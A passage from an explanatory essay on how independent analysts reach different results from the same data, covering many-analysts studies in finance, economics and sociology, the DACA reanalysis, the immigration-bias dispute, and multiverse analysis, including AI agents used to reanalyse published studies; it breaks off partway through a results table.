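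According to the 2023 version, nonstandard errors were 25% smaller for each standard deviation increase in the reproducibility of a paper's results, and 33% smaller for each standard deviation increase in its peer rating. Teams whose members had better credentials had slightly larger nonstandard errors (2.8%). The range covering the middle 80% of estimates was 12% to 18% narrower with higher quality on each of the three measures. Quality therefore seems to have made extreme results rarer, while a team's credentials did little to bring the middle half of the estimates together.

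The peer ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the evaluators saw each paper's results and may have rated a paper lower if its estimate seemed implausible. If so, a high rating would partly reflect how close the estimate was to the others, and not only how good the method was.

The teams could also revise their work in several stages after receiving feedback. No single stage reduced the nonstandard error by a statistically significant amount, but together they reduced it by 47%, and the width of the middle 80% of estimates fell by 68%. This does not show that the estimates became more accurate, since nobody knows the true trends. Feedback may have corrected mistakes, but it may also have taught teams what their colleagues expected to see.

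Before learning the results, the teams predicted the spread of the estimates and were paid according to how accurate their predictions were. Most underestimated the spread. Menkveld and colleagues suggest this is why nonstandard errors attracted so little attention until recently.

### One hundred published claims

The finance study measured disagreement over six hypotheses about one market. The 2026 project on 100 published claims is the best evidence so far on disagreement across the social and behavioural sciences, because its organisers did not choose the datasets for being contentious. They started with 600 articles from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018 and drawn at random from a pool of about 30,000. They excluded articles whose data they could not obtain, whose published result failed an attempt to reproduce it, or that had no claim they could match to a single statistical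 test. From each remaining article they took one claim originally supported by a statistically significant result.

457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, and most received 100 dollars each. They worked alone and chose studies that suited their expertise. They reported their conclusions and effect sizes in separate tasks.

The organisers could convert the original result to Cohen's d for 95 of the studies, and they compared these results with 396 effect sizes from reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalysis effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original. This is a demanding standard, because at the invented firm, where the gap of 8,000 is 0.87 in Cohen's d, 0.05 is about 460 a year, so an analyst would have to report a gap between about 7,540 and 8,460. When the organisers widened the margin to 0.20, or about 1,840 a year at the firm, 57% of the effect sizes met it. Every reanalysis was within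 0.05 of the original in 5 of the 95 studies, and within 0.20 in 23% of them.

The analysts agreed much more on conclusions than on effect sizes. While 34% of the effect sizes were near the original, analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the 504 reanalyses. They found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and the opposite effect in 2%. In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst supported the original claim.

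| | All studies | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 | 44% of 147 | 28% of 249 |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% of 504 | 82% of 182 | 69% of 322 |
| Reanalyses with no effect or an inconclusive result | 24% of 504 | 17% of 182 | 28% of 322 |
| Claims that all their analysts supported | 34% of 100 | 47% of 36 | 27% of 64 |

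The 74% figure is the better guide to how likely a second analyst is to confirm a published claim. The 34% figure, the share of claims that every analyst supported, depends heavily on how many analysts examined each claim. If every claim had a 74% chance of support from each analyst, five analysts would all support it 22% of the time, and ten would do so 5% of the time. The actual figure is higher than 22% because some claims are more robust than others. Under a looser standard, more than half of the analysts supported the claim in 80 of the 100 studies.

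Experiments held up better than observational studies on each measure in the table, probably because an experimenter controls how the data arise and has fewer variables to choose among. Still, more than half of the effect sizes from experiments differed from the original by more than 0.05. Results held up about equally well in economics, political science and psychology. Larger samples did not bring analysts closer to the original result, which fits the formula above, since more data reduces only the sampling variance.

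The reanalyses also found smaller effects than the original articles. Excluding values above 5, the median effect size fell from 0.43 in the original results to 0.35 in the reanalyses, and the mean fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The organisers say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The selection of claims may also have contributed, because every original result was statistically significant. Some probably reached significance partly by chance, and a different analysis would tend to give a weaker result. This would also help explain why so many more reanalyses found no effect than found the opposite effect.

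The organisers state several limits. One hundred articles are a tiny fraction of the literature, and they may not be typical, because the project left out studies whose data it could not obtain or whose results it could not reproduce, and the analysts chose which studies to work on. Leaving out failed reproductions probably makes the remaining claims look more robust than those in the literature as a whole. Five analysts per study are too few to show the full range of possible results. The conversion to Cohen's d rests on assumptions that do not always hold. Some differences may come from weak reanalyses or weak original analyses rather than from equally good choices, and nobody knows whether the project's quality checks were stricter than those the original articles went through. The organisers describe the project as exploratory and report proportions without statistical tests, so the contrast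 between experiments and observational studies still needs to be tested.

### Comparing the spread with sampling error

Cohen's d gives the distance between two estimates, but not whether that distance is large compared with the uncertainty that analysts already report. Holzmeister and colleagues measure this with a heterogeneity factor, H, which is the total uncertainty divided by the ordinary standard error:

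H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Multiplying an ordinary standard error by H gives the total uncertainty. H would be 1 if analysts did not differ, and it is 1.41 when σ and τ are both 0.10.

They calculated H from 18 projects, in each of which the organisers had varied only the population, the study design or the analysis. The five estimates for the analysis came from the football study, one on applied economics and one on religion and well-being.

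| What varied | Number of estimates | Median H | Range of H | An interval of ±0.196 becomes, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | ±0.21 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | ±0.66 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | ±0.80 |

In these projects, analysts' choices added much more uncertainty than sampling did. The highest H, 12.69, is from the football study and depends on two teams with very small standard errors. Without those teams, H is 2.72.

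All five estimates for analysis come from observational data, and Holzmeister and colleagues would expect less analytical variation in a typical experiment. Their method also treats the analysts' results as independent even though the analysts shared a dataset, and this makes the estimates of H too low. But they acknowledge the criticism that many-analysts studies exaggerate analytical variation when the research question is ambiguous. A better design would give each analyst a separate random part of one dataset, but Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

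Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, argue that the low figure for populations depends on which people the projects sampled. Their objection affects the comparison between populations and analyses, but not the estimates for analyses.

A large H would make a single significant result weaker evidence. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 300 of which are true. Their tests detect 90% of the true ones and wrongly give a significant result for 5% of the false ones. They get 270 correct significant results and 35 false ones, so 89% of their significant results are correct. Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that if H is 2, and "true" means true on average across the defensible analyses, the figure falls to 49%. The researchers would then get about 222 correct significant results and 229 false ones.

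Holzmeister and colleagues say that, on a cautious reading of their estimates, allowing for the analysts' choices would roughly double the standard error. They think it is too early to recommend a particular multiplier, because the evidence is thin and they do not know how H differs between fields.

### Disagreement over tiny effects

Another weakness of H is that it depends on the size of the dataset. If a survey is so large that the standard error is 0.005, and the analysts' results have a standard deviation of 0.02, H is about 4.1. That is as high as the median in the table above, although the analysts differ by amounts that hardly anyone would care about. Holzmeister and colleagues could not check for this by comparing the spreads in absolute terms, because none of the estimates for analysis were in standardised units.

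Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele make a related objection to the immigration study, in which teams reported significant estimates in both directions. They point out that nearly all the estimates were close to zero. In a large dataset, one team might get −0.02 and another 0.02, both statistically significant, while a third gets 0.005 and reports no effect. Judged by significance, the teams reach three different conclusions, even though all of them estimate that immigration makes hardly any difference to support for social policy.

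This is a good objection to reading the study as evidence that social scientists can get any answer they like from a dataset. Nearly every team would have given much the same answer to a politician who asked whether immigration would destroy support for the welfare state. The objection is less persuasive as a defence of how researchers usually report their work. The dispute in this literature is largely about whether immigration reduces support at all, and a team that published a significant negative estimate would normally present it as evidence that it does. A small standardised effect can also matter when it applies to a whole population, so anyone who calls an effect negligible has to justify that for the purpose at hand.

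The objection applies much less to some of the other studies. In the finance study, the middle half of the estimates for market efficiency spanned nearly seven percentage points a year, enough to turn a decline into a substantial improvement. In the project on 100 published claims, 43% of the effect sizes differed from the original by more than 0.20, while the median original effect was only 0.43.

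## Why competent analysts disagree

Analysts who get different answers from the same data may have interpreted the question differently, measured the same concept in different ways, cleaned the data differently or chosen different models. Some may have made mistakes, lacked skill or been swayed by what they expected to find. An ordinary many-analysts study can hardly separate these causes, because each analyst makes all the decisions at once. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which researchers fixed some of the decisions in advance and checked whether the results became more similar.

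### Several questions in one sentence

Auspurg and Brüderl, the sociologists who reanalysed the football study in 2021, think the main problem was its question. The organisers had asked whether dark-skinned players are more likely than light-skinned players to receive red cards. After reading the teams' reports, they counted at least four ways teams had interpreted the question.

Some teams took the sentence literally and estimated the overall difference between the two groups, which requires no covariates. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, meaning whether they treat a dark-skinned player differently from a light-skinned player who is otherwise the same. The two readings lead to different equations:

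red cards = α + β × skin tone + error

red cards = α* + β* × skin tone + covariates + error

The estimands β and β* differ whenever the covariates are related to both skin tone and red cards. A difference in red cards that arises because the two groups play in different positions would count towards β but not β*. Estimates of both could be correct, like the two pay gaps at the invented firm.

Other teams looked for the variables that best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was one of them. This approach can bring in variables that distort an estimate of discrimination, such as goals scored. A player who gets a red card misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, so he has less time to score. Adjusting for goals therefore partly adjusts for a consequence of red cards. The remaining teams treated the project as an invitation to try unorthodox methods and widen the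 pool of results, and Auspurg and Brüderl attribute some of the outliers to them.

To test their explanation, Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about discrimination and used theory to decide which covariates it required. They then ran a multiverse analysis of hundreds of specifications to cover the decisions that theory left open. The estimates still varied, but much less than the 29 teams' estimates. They concluded that the football study had not discredited social science, and that social scientists need to define their estimands more precisely.

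Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis shows that a well-defined question can narrow the range of answers, but it is weaker evidence about why the 29 teams disagreed. A more direct test would have been to group the teams by the question they were answering and compare the spread within and between groups. Auspurg and Brüderl decided against this because most of the reports gave a method and a result but no explicit question. Their reanalysis also removed several other possible causes of disagreement along with the ambiguity, because a computer doesn't misread instructions and the two people who wrote its list of specifications shared a causal theory.

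Other evidence suggests that a clear question does not guarantee agreement. Ecologists got a wide range of answers to a plain question about nestlings, and the AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) disagreed even though the organisers had specified the estimand.

The same ambiguity can arise when a concept can be measured in different ways. In the study of online discussions, the choice of measures explained variation that statistical choices could not. In the immigration study, "immigration" could mean the share of a country's population born abroad or its net migration each year. A country that admitted many people decades ago and few since would score high on the first and low on the second. Organisers can remove this choice by naming the measure they want, but analysts may still turn the same definition into different data.

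### Taking the choices away in stages

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) asked 146 teams to do the same task three times, with fewer choices each time, to separate the effects of the question, the research design and the data cleaning on researchers' results. The participants were applied microeconomists, 87% of whom had doctorates, and the organisers offered each of them 2,000 dollars for finishing.

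The task concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an American programme that began in 2012 and gives undocumented immigrants who arrived as children renewable two-year permission to work. The teams all used the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, to estimate how much eligibility for DACA changed the probability that Mexican-born people of Mexican ethnicity worked full-time (at least 35 hours a week) between 2013 and 2016. The organisers had fixed the outcome, population and period before the first stage, so their question was much more precise than the one about red cards.

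In the first stage, teams chose their own research design. In the second, the organisers specified who counted as eligible and who to compare them with, and told the teams to compare how full-time work had changed in the two groups after 2012. In the third, the teams had the same instructions and a dataset the organisers had cleaned.

| | Free choice of design | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
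|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle half of estimates, precise ones counting more (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, all estimates counting equally | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation of estimates (percentage points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
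| Estimates that were statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The shared design made the teams' samples much more alike but their estimates slightly more varied. The organisers had expected each restriction to narrow the estimates, and they attributed much of the unexpected result to teams that had not followed the instructions. They reported that 20–25% of teams applied the eligibility definition exactly, but their breakdown by research field adds up to 47 of 145, or 32%. The second-stage estimates formed two clusters, a larger one near the first-stage results and a smaller one near what most teams would find in the third stage. Most of the smaller cluster came from teams that had applied the definition exactly.

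A mistake by the organisers may also have contributed. The first-stage instructions left out a rule that eligible people must have finished high school or served in the armed forces. Teams in the first two stages were therefore estimating the effect on somewhat different groups of people.

In the third stage, when teams had cleaned data, the middle of the distribution of estimates was 40% narrower than in the second (2.4 points, down from 4.0). But extreme estimates remained, with one team reporting that the programme had reduced full-time work by 81 percentage points and another that it had increased it by 65. These outliers kept the standard deviation from falling, and none of the changes in the variance of the estimates was statistically significant. All the teams went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also explain part of the narrowing. The evidence that data cleaning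 matters is reasonably good for typical analysts, but the outliers must have come from something else, since those teams had the same cleaned data as everyone else.

Cleaning also changed the median effect, which rose from 3.2 to 5.0 points when the organisers prepared the data, although the question and design stayed the same.

### Cleaning choices and plain mistakes

Some of the differences in cleaning were defensible. To be eligible, a person had to have lived in the United States continuously since 15 June 2007, but an analyst who knows only the year of arrival cannot tell whether someone who came in 2007 qualifies. In the second stage, 58 teams counted 2007 arrivals as eligible and 44 did not. The choice made little difference here, with median estimates of 3.4 and 2.8 points respectively.

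Others were errors. Eligible people must have arrived before their sixteenth birthday, but 21 teams included people who arrived at 16. Four teams counted people who had never served in the armed forces as meeting the education-or-service rule, probably because the survey codes non-veterans as 1 and veterans as 2. A reader of the finished article would see only that the team had restricted its sample to eligible people.

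The organisers found these cases by reading the code that defined each team's sample. For an earlier version of the paper, they had relied on the teams' own descriptions, which departed from the instructions about as often. Coding errors therefore cannot explain every case, and some teams must have misunderstood the instructions or knowingly chosen not to follow them.

A small data-cleaning decision can determine whether a finding holds up. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), for which AI agents reanalysed published studies, reports one finance study in which 95% of the specifications kept the sign of the original effect but the conclusion had a survival rate of only 17%. The paper identifies two decisive choices, a rule for cleaning the sample and the method of calculating standard errors when the data contain few independent groups.

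Huntington-Klein and Portner argue that data cleaning produces arbitrary differences because economists have no shared standards for it. Doctoral programmes teach research design and reviewers criticise it, but few people teach or review cleaning. The code that accompanies an article often starts from an already processed dataset, so the two organisers recommend publishing the cleaning code too. They think analysts can depart from a common practice but should have a reason for doing so.

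### Model choice and the unexplained variance

The economists' 435 submissions over the three stages contained 333 different sets of covariates, and 64% of submissions used a set that no other researcher chose. This variation made little difference to the estimates, though the organisers warn that this is probably specific to the task. How researchers entered a covariate mattered more. Submissions that treated the effect of age as linear gave an average effect of 5.8 points, against 2.4 for those that estimated a separate effect for each age. Part of that gap may come from outliers, since the estimates in the first group varied about five times as much.

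In the last two of the three stages, statistical methods had more influence on significance than on the size of the effect. The type of model, the use of survey weights and the method of calculating standard errors together accounted for 16%, 7% and 2% of the variance in the estimates in stages one, two and three, and for 3%, 23% and 34% of the variance in whether a result was significant. Two teams with the same estimate could draw opposite conclusions because only one had allowed for similarities among people in the same state.

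In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work and used a statistical model to try to predict the results from those decisions. The model left more than 95% of the variance in the estimates unexplained, which means that it predicted a team's estimate little better than guessing the average would have. The results were still not random, because the same code run on the same data gives the same estimate every time.

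One reason is that choices can matter in combination without mattering separately. Suppose that teams make only two choices, how to measure immigration and which policy to ask about, and get these estimates:

| | Share of population born abroad | Net migration each year |
|---|---|---|
| Support for job programmes | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Support for housing programmes | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Each row and each column averages zero, so if the four combinations are equally common, a model that gives each choice a separate effect will explain none of the variance. But anyone who knows both choices can predict the estimate exactly. Something like this seems to have happened in the real study. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a later simulation of the possible choices in the same data, which confirmed that no single choice explained much, but combinations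 of choices explained much of the meaningful variation.

The data contain far too few teams to test every combination of decisions. The 103 decisions that more than one team made would allow about 10³¹ combinations even if each had only two options, but only 71 teams submitted usable models. With too few teams, the calculation can also fail in the other direction, because when there are almost as many decisions as teams, a model can fit the differences between teams even if the decisions have nothing to do with the results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) repeated the calculation with 15 of the decisions, and on a sample of only 20 teams the estimate for differences between teams jumped to about 81%. The paper treats this estimate as unstable and uses the full set of teams instead.

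The percentage also doesn't measure how large the variance is. Most of the immigration estimates were close to zero, so the unexplained 95% is a share of a fairly small spread. The figure does show that a reader can predict very little from the main features of a team's method. Knowing the type of model or set of countries a team used is little help in predicting whether it found that immigration weakens support for social policy.

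### Does skill help?

Better analysts mostly do not agree with each other more than other analysts do, though they should if lack of skill caused the disagreement. In the football study, teams with more statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the others. In the ecology study, reviewers rated analyses with unusual results no lower than the rest. Breznau and colleagues found that expertise barely predicted the results on immigration.

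Huntington-Klein and Portner, who organised the economics study, tested this in a two-person many-analysts study of their own. Each separately analysed whether the researchers' characteristics were related to their estimates. They used different outcomes, methods and characteristics, but both found that occupation, experience and demographics predicted little. The one exception was that users of the programming language R reported outlying estimates more often than users of the statistics package Stata.

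Teams also did not keep their place in the distribution from one stage to the next. The correlation was 0.20 between a team's first and second estimates, 0.08 between its second and third, and 0.02 between its first and third. A lasting trait, such as carelessness or a wish to find that the programme worked, should have made the same teams report high or low estimates each time.

Specialist knowledge did not clearly help teams follow the instructions. Labour economists applied the definition of eligibility exactly about as often as economists who worked on neither labour nor immigration (32% and 33%). All four researchers who worked on immigration but not labour applied it exactly, but none of the eight who worked on both did. The samples are too small to show much.

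Reviews by other participants had no consistent effect on the economists' estimates. The review was mild, since nobody had to satisfy the reviewer and most researchers chose not to revise. In the finance study, feedback narrowed the spread of estimates. Nonstandard errors were smaller for more reproducible papers but not for teams with better credentials. Whether a paper's code reproduces its results may therefore be a better guide to its reliability than its authors' credentials.

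None of this shows that skill is irrelevant to analysis, because the organisers had already selected for it by requiring published work, a doctorate or professional experience. Comparing experienced economists with very experienced ones reveals little about what would happen if complete beginners took part.

### Prior beliefs

Analysts may lean, knowingly or not, towards methods that give the answer they favour, but in the football study, team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were only weakly related to their teams' results. Breznau and colleagues also reported that prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted the results on immigration.

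Borjas and Breznau think the second finding came from how the original team tested it. The team's preferred model included both the researchers' views on immigration and the methods they used. If researchers' views affect their results by influencing which methods they choose, holding the methods constant removes the effect the model is meant to measure. An analyst of the invented firm would make the same mistake by holding job grade constant when managers were passing women over for promotion.

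Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. In the raw data, the groups' average estimates differed little, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a negative number means that immigration reduces support for social policy. The difference was clearer among significant results. About 12% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were significant and negative, compared with about 3% of the pro-immigration teams'.

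After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between pro- and anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 0.031. This is the difference between the 16th and the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. They traced it to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the questions about different policies into one measure
- whether to use the share of people born abroad or net migration
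- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an expected estimate, the average estimate from all the models that used it. The gap between the two groups' expected estimates was 0.058, or 68% of the full gap. This figure is probably too high because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages. The expected estimates for those combinations are therefore those teams' own averages, which include the effects of every other choice they made.

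Four or five other participants scored each team's method from a description, without seeing the team's results. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the reviewers recognised designs likely to produce outlying results. They also accept that reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

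Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but argued that the main result depends on a coding error. They said the error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the relationship between views and results was no longer significant. The relationship also disappeared when they used the outcome and weighting from the original immigration study, which Breznau co-wrote.

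*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter article that sides with the critics, explains how the four teams dropped out. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with the same disciplinary background, and each of these teams was the only one in its category, so it had no comparison. The article also quotes the critics' objection that the relationship is close to zero before the adjustment for discipline. This pattern is rare, and they say it often indicates a badly specified model unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for discipline because disciplines train people in different methods and may also attract people with different politics. But that does not explain why differences between disciplines should have hidden the effect.

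In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and say that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. They point out that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and of data collected for another purpose.

Both sides ran many specifications on the same data. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and, according to the newsletter, found a significant effect only in the original specification and two close variants. The two pairs disagreed even about which analytic choices to consider. Borjas and Breznau combined the choices they had made in their own regressions, while their critics changed how the disciplines were coded and how the models were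 weighted.

The evidence that political views influenced these results is weak because the unadjusted gap is small, the adjusted gap depends on disputed choices, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. Some researchers may also have hidden anti-immigration views, since they knew the organisers would see their answers. But Borjas and Breznau are right that holding methods constant could hide the influence of belief, so the original null result is also weak evidence against such influence. The records include the models each team submitted but not those it tried and abandoned, where a preference for one answer would be easiest to see.

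## What "no single correct interpretation" means

Borjas, Breznau and their critics could not agree even on which analytic choices to compare. It is tempting to conclude from such disputes that data can never settle anything. People who say that a dataset has no single correct interpretation may mean that, or they may mean something much milder. At least three claims go by the same words, and each is stronger than the one before it:

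- A question in ordinary language can fit several estimands.
- Analysts who agree on one estimand can still choose among several methods of estimating it, and no shared standard ranks those methods.
- No amount of further evidence would settle which answer is right.

### The three claims at the invented firm

The claim about estimands is clearly true of the invented payroll. "Does the firm pay women less than men?" could refer to the average gap of 8,000, the median gap of 20,000 or the gap of zero within grades. But the ambiguity is in the question, and more precise wording removes it. Any competent analyst who has the full payroll and is asked for the difference in average pay between all women and all men will get 8,000.

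Illustrating the claim about methods requires a flaw in the data. Suppose the firm has lost the records of 20 of its 100 men. Of the other 80, 24 are junior and 56 are senior. Two analysts agree to estimate the average gap among all 200 staff. One assumes that the missing men resemble the men on file and gets 8,000. The other suspects that the firm is slow to file records for new recruits, treats all 20 as junior and gets 5,200. The remaining records don't show which assumption is right, so both estimates of the same estimand are defensible.

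Further evidence could settle this disagreement. If the payroll office finds the records, and 6 of the men are junior and 14 senior, the gap is 8,000. Evidence could also help show whether managers passed women over for promotion, although the relevant files may no longer exist. But evidence could not settle whether a gap that arises through promotion should count as "paying women less", because two people could agree on every fact about the firm and still answer differently if they care about different things.

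### What the many-analysts studies support

The studies most strongly support the claim about estimands. Teams read the football question in at least four ways, and the immigration and status studies let analysts choose between measures of different things. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a book chapter on multiverse analysis, attributes this problem to the loose link between social theories and statistical models. A researcher must turn many approximate ideas into "a single, exact regression model", and the theory rarely determines which one.

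Good evidence also supports the claim about methods. In the study of the DACA immigration programme, the teams' estimates still varied after the organisers had fixed the estimand, the design and the data. However, some of those teams had misread the instructions, so not all of the remaining variation came from defensible choices.

*One statistical analysis must not rule them all* (Wagenmakers, Sarafoglou and Aczel, 2022) describes another example, from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 a British government advisory group asked nine teams to estimate the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The teams chose among data on deaths, hospital admissions and testing, and among several kinds of model. Their estimates varied even though the question was clear. Because the teams used different data, this was not a many-analysts study in the strict sense.

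Whether a field has a shared standard can change over time. For example, when regions adopted a policy in different years, economists used to include regions that had already adopted it in the comparison group. Most economists once thought this was reasonable, but it is now hard to defend because it can distort the estimate and newer methods avoid it.

Many-analysts studies cannot support the strongest claim, that no evidence could settle which interpretation is correct, because the organisers gave every team the same data and nobody could collect more. The football records cannot show why darker-skinned players receive more red cards, but match recordings might, if people judged the fouls without seeing the players' skin. In *Conflicting results and statistical malleability*, Maziarz argues for accepting a plurality of empirical results, since studies with different but plausible designs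 can conflict. But such conflicts do not show that a better design could never resolve them.

### One careful analysis or many

Wagenmakers and colleagues think that researchers should stop relying on one analysis per article. They argue that even in the best circumstances, other sensible analyses would probably have given different results. Suppose one team estimates an epidemic's reproduction number, R, at 1.1 with a narrow margin of error. A government would conclude that the epidemic is growing, and would want to know if an equally good model put R at 0.95, meaning that it is shrinking. According to Academica's *Moving from single analysis to multi-team, multiple analyses in research*, the three researchers also answer the objections that journals would refuse projects with multiple analyses and that the benefits would not justify the effort. They cite particle physics and climate science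 as fields that already test alternative models routinely, according to ELTE, a university in Budapest.

Others reply that a precise causal question usually leaves few valid analyses, so running many mostly adds bad ones. Auspurg, one of the sociologists who reanalysed the football study, made this case in a letter to *PNAS* after reanalysing a prominent study. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) quotes her conclusion that "robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions". She argues that unjustified models can make a solid finding look uncertain.

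*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) develops the argument with causal graphs, diagrams of which variables affect which others. The diagram determines which covariates an analyst should adjust for. An analyst who thinks managers at the invented firm pass women over for promotion should not compare staff within grades, but one who thinks men are senior only because they joined earlier can. The two analysts disagree about how the firm works, and plotting both results on one chart would hide that.

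The paper applies this approach to three well-known multiverses. One result still looked fragile. In another, the instability came from specifications that the causal assumptions ruled out. In the third, the same estimates led to the opposite conclusion about whether the finding was fragile.

This is a strong argument about covariates, but analysts can't use a causal graph to decide how to clean a sample or calculate a standard error. In the DACA study, typical estimates moved closer together only when the organisers supplied cleaned data. Analysts may also disagree about the graph itself, and often they cannot use the data to settle who is right. A precise question leaves few valid analyses for a researcher who has settled the causal assumptions and has clean data, but many researchers have neither.

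### Defensible, wrong and equivalent analyses

An analysis is defensible if it estimates the stated estimand with a method that suits how the data arose, and the analyst can justify each choice with reasons that informed critics would accept, even if they would have chosen differently. A defensible analysis can still give an incorrect answer. The analyst who treated the 20 missing men as junior had a reason, but was off by 2,800.

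A wrong analysis fails one of these requirements regardless of its result. Some teams in the DACA study counted people who had never served in the armed forces as veterans, which cannot be justified. In the football study, adjusting for goals scored is a less obvious mistake because it looks like ordinary caution.

Two defensible analyses are equivalent if they estimate the same quantity about equally well, so that nobody has a reason to prefer either. In the football data, two people rated each player's skin tone. An analysis that uses only the first person's ratings is equivalent to one that uses only the second's, provided neither person was more careful. Averaging the two sets of ratings is better than using either alone because it reduces noise. At the invented firm, the average gap and the gap within grades are both defensible, but they are not equivalent because they measure different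 things.

The psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish choices that are truly equivalent from choices that are not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), they argue that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justifying them, and that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". Often nobody knows whether two options are equivalent. *ForkSCOPE* describes a procedure by Heyman and others in which independent raters judge equivalence, so that the decision is at least not left to someone who wants a particular result.

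*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) requires each included specification to be theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. Redundant specifications are the same analysis in a different form, such as one using annual pay and another using monthly pay multiplied by twelve, so they always give identical answers. Equivalent specifications can give somewhat different answers, and those differences are worth reporting.

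### How a multiverse analysis works

*Boba* (2020), which introduced a software tool for multiverse analysis, describes the method as listing all the reasonable options at each decision point before seeing results, combining them in every possible way, running each complete analysis and interpreting the results together.

At the invented firm, an analyst might list three forks: whether to compare all staff or staff in the same grade, whether to use the average or the median, and how to treat the 20 missing men. Two options at each fork make eight specifications, with these pay gaps:

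| | Missing men resemble the others | Missing men are all junior |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, average | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| All staff, median | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Same grade, average | 0 | 0 |
| Same grade, median | 0 | 0 |

A specification curve shows such results in one chart. The analyst plots the estimates from smallest to largest, usually with a confidence interval around each. Here the curve would begin with four zeros, rise to 5,200 and 8,000, and end with two estimates of 20,000. Under each point, a grid marks the options that produced it. The four zeros would all sit above the mark for "same grade", so the reader could see which fork matters most.

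If the staff are a sample from a larger company, the analyst can also test the whole curve. She shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" at random among the staff, so that any remaining gap is due to chance, and runs all eight specifications again. After repeating this several thousand times, she can see how often chance alone produces a curve as far from zero as the real one. With this single test, she doesn't have to interpret eight p-values that all depend on the same people.

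However, this is a poor multiverse. The four specifications that find no gap are redundant, because everyone in a grade is paid the same and the other choices therefore cannot affect the result. Since these are half of the specifications, a reader might wrongly conclude that the evidence is evenly split. The remaining estimates mix averages with medians, which are different estimands. The only unresolved question about method is whether the average gap is 8,000 or 5,200. A better report would show a separate curve for each estimand.

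Curves with hundreds of specifications are harder to read. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), researchers have not agreed on how to summarise them. Many fit a statistical model that predicts the estimates from the choices, but that model may not capture how the choices affect the estimates. In the immigration study, for example, choices that explained little on their own explained much more together.

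### Ten published studies and their survival rates

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao used AI agents to build multiverses for ten published studies. In an earlier pilot, 150 agents had disagreed much as human teams do. The studies came from a leading management journal and covered information systems, finance and economics. All were non-experimental, although some used natural experiments.

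For each study, one agent first reproduced the published estimate. A second agent then listed every plausible option at every fork, including options it suspected were wrong. A third rated each option with a rubric based on the three conditions of Simonsohn and his co-authors, and chose the significance test before any estimates existed. A fourth ran the specifications, and a fifth checked the code. The checks found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and the agents fixed them before reporting anything. People reviewed which published claim the agents would test, but did not change the agents' ratings.

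The agents listed 1,857 options across the ten studies. They rated 952 (51%) valid, 624 (34%) questionable and 281 (15%) invalid. They excluded the invalid options and kept but flagged the questionable ones. Combining every valid option would have produced too many specifications, so they combined only the options for the four to eight most important decisions in each study and set the other decisions to a default. They also added some questionable options as extra cases, which brought the total to 1,755 specifications.

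Gao and Xiao then calculated each conclusion's survival rate, the share of valid specifications in which the estimate keeps its published sign and is statistically significant. They excluded options that changed the estimand. They also had a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole procedure independently.

| Study | Specifications | Kept the published sign | Survival rate | Survival rate, second model |
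|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
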